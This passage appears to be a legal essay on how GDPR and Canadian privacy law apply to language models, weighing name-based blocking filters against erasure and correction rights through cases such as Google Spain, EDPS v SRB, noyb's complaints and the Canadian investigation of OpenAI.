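Under Recital 26 in the GDPR's preamble, a person is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify them by methods reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court excluded methods that are illegal or that take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

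Identifying a person from a text now takes less time and money, since an agent can try to identify the writer of an interview for a few dollars or less. A text that nobody could realistically have traced when it was published may therefore become personal data later, even if its wording stays the same. Storing data counts as processing, so a company that keeps the text can't rely on an assessment it made years ago. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, add that the assessment must allow for future technology.

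Most attempts to identify people in the Anthropic interviews failed, even though they were cheap. A publisher could argue that a success rate of 3 or 4% is insignificant, and the Court has not set a numerical threshold for that term. But an average is a poor measure of the risk to people whose details make them easy to find.

### Identifiable to whom?

A developer in another country may not know who brings the ships into Garrowport. Whether that matters depends partly on *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. Whether the comments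 were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether it could reasonably identify the people behind the codes. They remained personal data for the Board, which held the key to the codes, and the Board had to tell people about the recipient when it collected their comments.

This judgment probably gives the developer of a public chatbot only a weak argument that "the pilot has Crohn's disease" is anonymous while the developer holds it. The Court repeated in the judgment that impersonal data can become personal when their holder passes them to people who can identify the person. Some of the chatbot's users live in Garrowport and may be able to identify the pilot.

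The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws proposed in November 2025, would strengthen the developer's argument. It would write into Article 4(1) that information is not personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person. A potential later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself make the information personal data for that company. The EU's data protection authorities urged legislators in February 2026 not to adopt this change. The European Parliament and the national governments must agree to it, and ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's commentary from June, still treated the Omnibus's outcome as open.

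### A remedy that depends on the name

European law defines personal data without requiring a name, but its best-known remedy depends on one. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of an auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In the 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the Court of Justice ruled that he could ask Google to remove the links from the results for his name, even though the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and could keep them online. People can still find the notices by searching for the auction without using his name.

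The Court concentrated on names because anyone who searches for a person's name gets a structured overview of the information about that person on the web and can use it to build a profile. This information may touch on many parts of the person's private life, and the Court reasoned that without a search engine, people could have connected it only with great difficulty, if at all.

This is probably the best legal argument for suppression by name. When someone asks a chatbot who Nora Tennick is, it does more than return a list of links, because it reads the sources and writes the profile itself. Blocking that answer prevents the harm the Court described and leaves the harbour's web page available to a captain who needs a pilot.

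The Court assumed that the user would have to type the name to get the profile, but a search-enabled agent can compile the same profile from a description of the person.

In guidelines on the 2014 judgment, European regulators said the remedy also covers variant spellings of a person's name, and pseudonyms that the person can show are linked to their real identity. Tennick could ask Google to delist results for "Nell Garrow", but she would first have to tell Google that the pseudonym is hers.

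Not every request succeeds. Staufer reports that Google approved between 48.2% and 96.8% of requests in the more sensitive categories, such as those about addresses, ethnicity or sexual orientation. It approved far fewer, between 3.4% and 34.4%, in categories such as political or professional information, which accounted for almost half of all requests. A chatbot company that blocked every name on request would skip this weighing of privacy against the public interest.

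### Are there personal data in a model?

Unlike Google's index, a language model has no entries that can be deleted. Regulators disagree about whether its weights contain any personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not contain personal data, because they store statistical relationships between pieces of words rather than information about people. In its view, storing a model is therefore not processing personal data, and nobody can demand erasure from the weights, but people keep their rights over what a system takes in and what it produces. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated conclusions.

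Nolte and colleagues reply that the format of the data is irrelevant. Nobody can see a person's face in the raw bytes of a JPEG file, but the file is personal data if software can turn it into a recognisable picture. They also edited GPT-J, a small language model, to change the surname it gave for the American president. The edited model gave the new name for the prompts they had targeted but the old name for a related prompt, so the old name must still have been somewhere in the weights.

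Hamburg's general claim is hard to reconcile with models that reliably recall celebrities' careers. That recall is weaker evidence about someone like Tennick, because a model may have retained nothing usable from a single forum post.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous but is not always. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. Regulators have to assess both likelihoods for each model separately, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

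Nolte and colleagues call this a very high bar. The experiments on unlearning suggest they are right, since models that had apparently forgotten someone often still answered questions that described the person without naming them. A developer that tested only questions containing the name would cover a small part of the Board's second test. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind the courts.

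California settled the same point by statute. Since January 2025, its consumer privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This does little for people who appear in web text. The law's ordinary right to deletion covers what a business collected from the consumer, so it does not cover the forum post, which Tennick's acquaintance wrote. The law's definition of personal information also excludes much publicly available information.

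A name filter is inadequate on either side of the European dispute over whether model weights contain personal data. If they do, the filter leaves those data in place. If they don't, as Hamburg argues, the developer has to deal only with outputs, but the filter still misses a name-free answer about the pilot's illness, which is an output about an identifiable person. The dispute matters only for whether a filter that caught every such output would be enough.

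### Is blocking the same as erasure?

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on any of six grounds, with five exceptions, one of which protects freedom of expression. The article does not specify how thoroughly the data must be erased. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, note that a company could delete the data from all its memory and storage, or make its service behave as if the data were gone. The second option is easier but leaves the company at legal risk, because another of its services may still use the data.

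Clearview AI, a face recognition company, collected billions of photographs without recording who was in them. When people asked for deletion, it could not find all their pictures, and several regulators fined it in 2022. The fines were also for collecting the photographs, so they are only limited evidence that a developer can't use the lack of an index of people in its training data as an excuse.

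Article 16 gives people a separate right to have inaccurate data corrected. A filter can remove a wrong date of birth from an answer, but it does not supply the correct one.

noyb's complaints test both rights. The first, from April 2024, concerns the public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. The second concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT described as a murderer. noyb argues that blocking only hides false data, and that the GDPR applies to what a company processes internally as much as to what it shows users.

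Yet the remedy it requests for Holmen does not go that far. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and "fine-tune" its model until the results about him are accurate. Fine-tuning is additional training, which makes a false statement less likely but doesn't guarantee its removal. According to noyb, Holmen could be certain the statement was gone only if OpenAI retrained the entire model. It is also disputed whether an invented story counts as personal data in the first place. Meyerdierks and Jansen argue that it does if it appears factual, as the one about Holmen did.

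The proposed Digital Omnibus would partly settle the question for sensitive data such as health records. A developer that finds such data in a model would have to remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer could instead effectively protect the data from being used in outputs or disclosed to others. Suppression would then be a lawful fallback, but a name filter that let through the question about the harbour pilot would hardly count as effective protection.

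### What regulators have decided

| Case against OpenAI | Latest known position | Ruling on whether blocking is enough |
|---|---|---|
| noyb's complaint about a birth date | With the Irish regulator, pending in December 2025 | None |
| noyb's complaint for Holmen | With the Irish regulator, pending in November 2026 | None |
| A Dutch resident's request for access to data | Settled in May 2025 | None |
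| Italy's €15 million fine | Annulled in March 2026 | None that still stands |
| Joint investigation by four Canadian regulators | Findings in May 2026 | Gaps found, under Canadian laws |

Italy came closest to setting a European precedent. Its regulator fined OpenAI in November 2024 for breaking several articles of the GDPR. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) lists the duty of accuracy among them. The Court of Rome annulled the decision without examining the alleged breaches, because it held that the case belonged to Ireland, where OpenAI had had a recognised European base since February 2024.

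Ireland's Data Protection Commission has published one settlement, in which a Dutch complainant had asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data used to train its models (*Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022*, 2025). OpenAI replied that it could search the training data for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find everything about a person. It found no instance of the complainant's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The complainant did not respond to the regulator's last letter, so the regulator treated the complaint as withdrawn.

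Article 11 of the GDPR suspends several rights, including erasure and rectification, when a company can't tell whose data it holds, unless the person provides extra information that lets the company identify them. Tennick could supply her job, her pen name and her son's name. OpenAI would then have to look for her under those descriptions as well as under her name.

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it could not yet untrain a model, so it handled deletion requests by adding a person's verified details to a blocklist and filtering them out of later training. It did this only when it could verify that the information related uniquely to the person who asked, which was often impossible for people with common names. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) calls the blocklist a pragmatic response to correction requests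 but finds that it left gaps, especially for people whose data OpenAI couldn't verify. The regulators concluded that OpenAI had failed to give people adequate ways to access, correct and delete their information.

These findings concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. The company told the regulators that it can now block single details about a public figure instead of everything about them. It also uses a tool to mask identifiers in its training data, including those that link an opinion or a characteristic to a person. In *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the federal regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, accepts that this tool and OpenAI's other measures may significantly reduce the risk to private individuals. The regulator relied on OpenAI's description of the tool, and it remains unclear whether the tool would recognise "our harbour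 pilot" as an identifier.

The federal office treated the case as conditionally resolved, and Quebec's regulator did the same for the rights of access, correction and deletion. The regulators in Alberta and British Columbia found that the models still rely on data collected without the consent their laws require. The commitments that settled the federal case do not include removing anyone from a model's weights.

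OpenAI had also argued that Canadian privacy laws do not apply to answers people generate for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators rejected this because the exemption protects individuals, not companies. Tennick's colleague therefore might not break privacy law by asking about her out of curiosity, but the company whose model answers would still have to comply with it.

One of OpenAI's commitments is to test a rule under which its models would refuse to give the name or birth date of a public figure's relatives who are minors, even when a current web page contains that information. The rule would apply to a child because of the family relationship, so the parents would not have to put the child's name on a blocklist.
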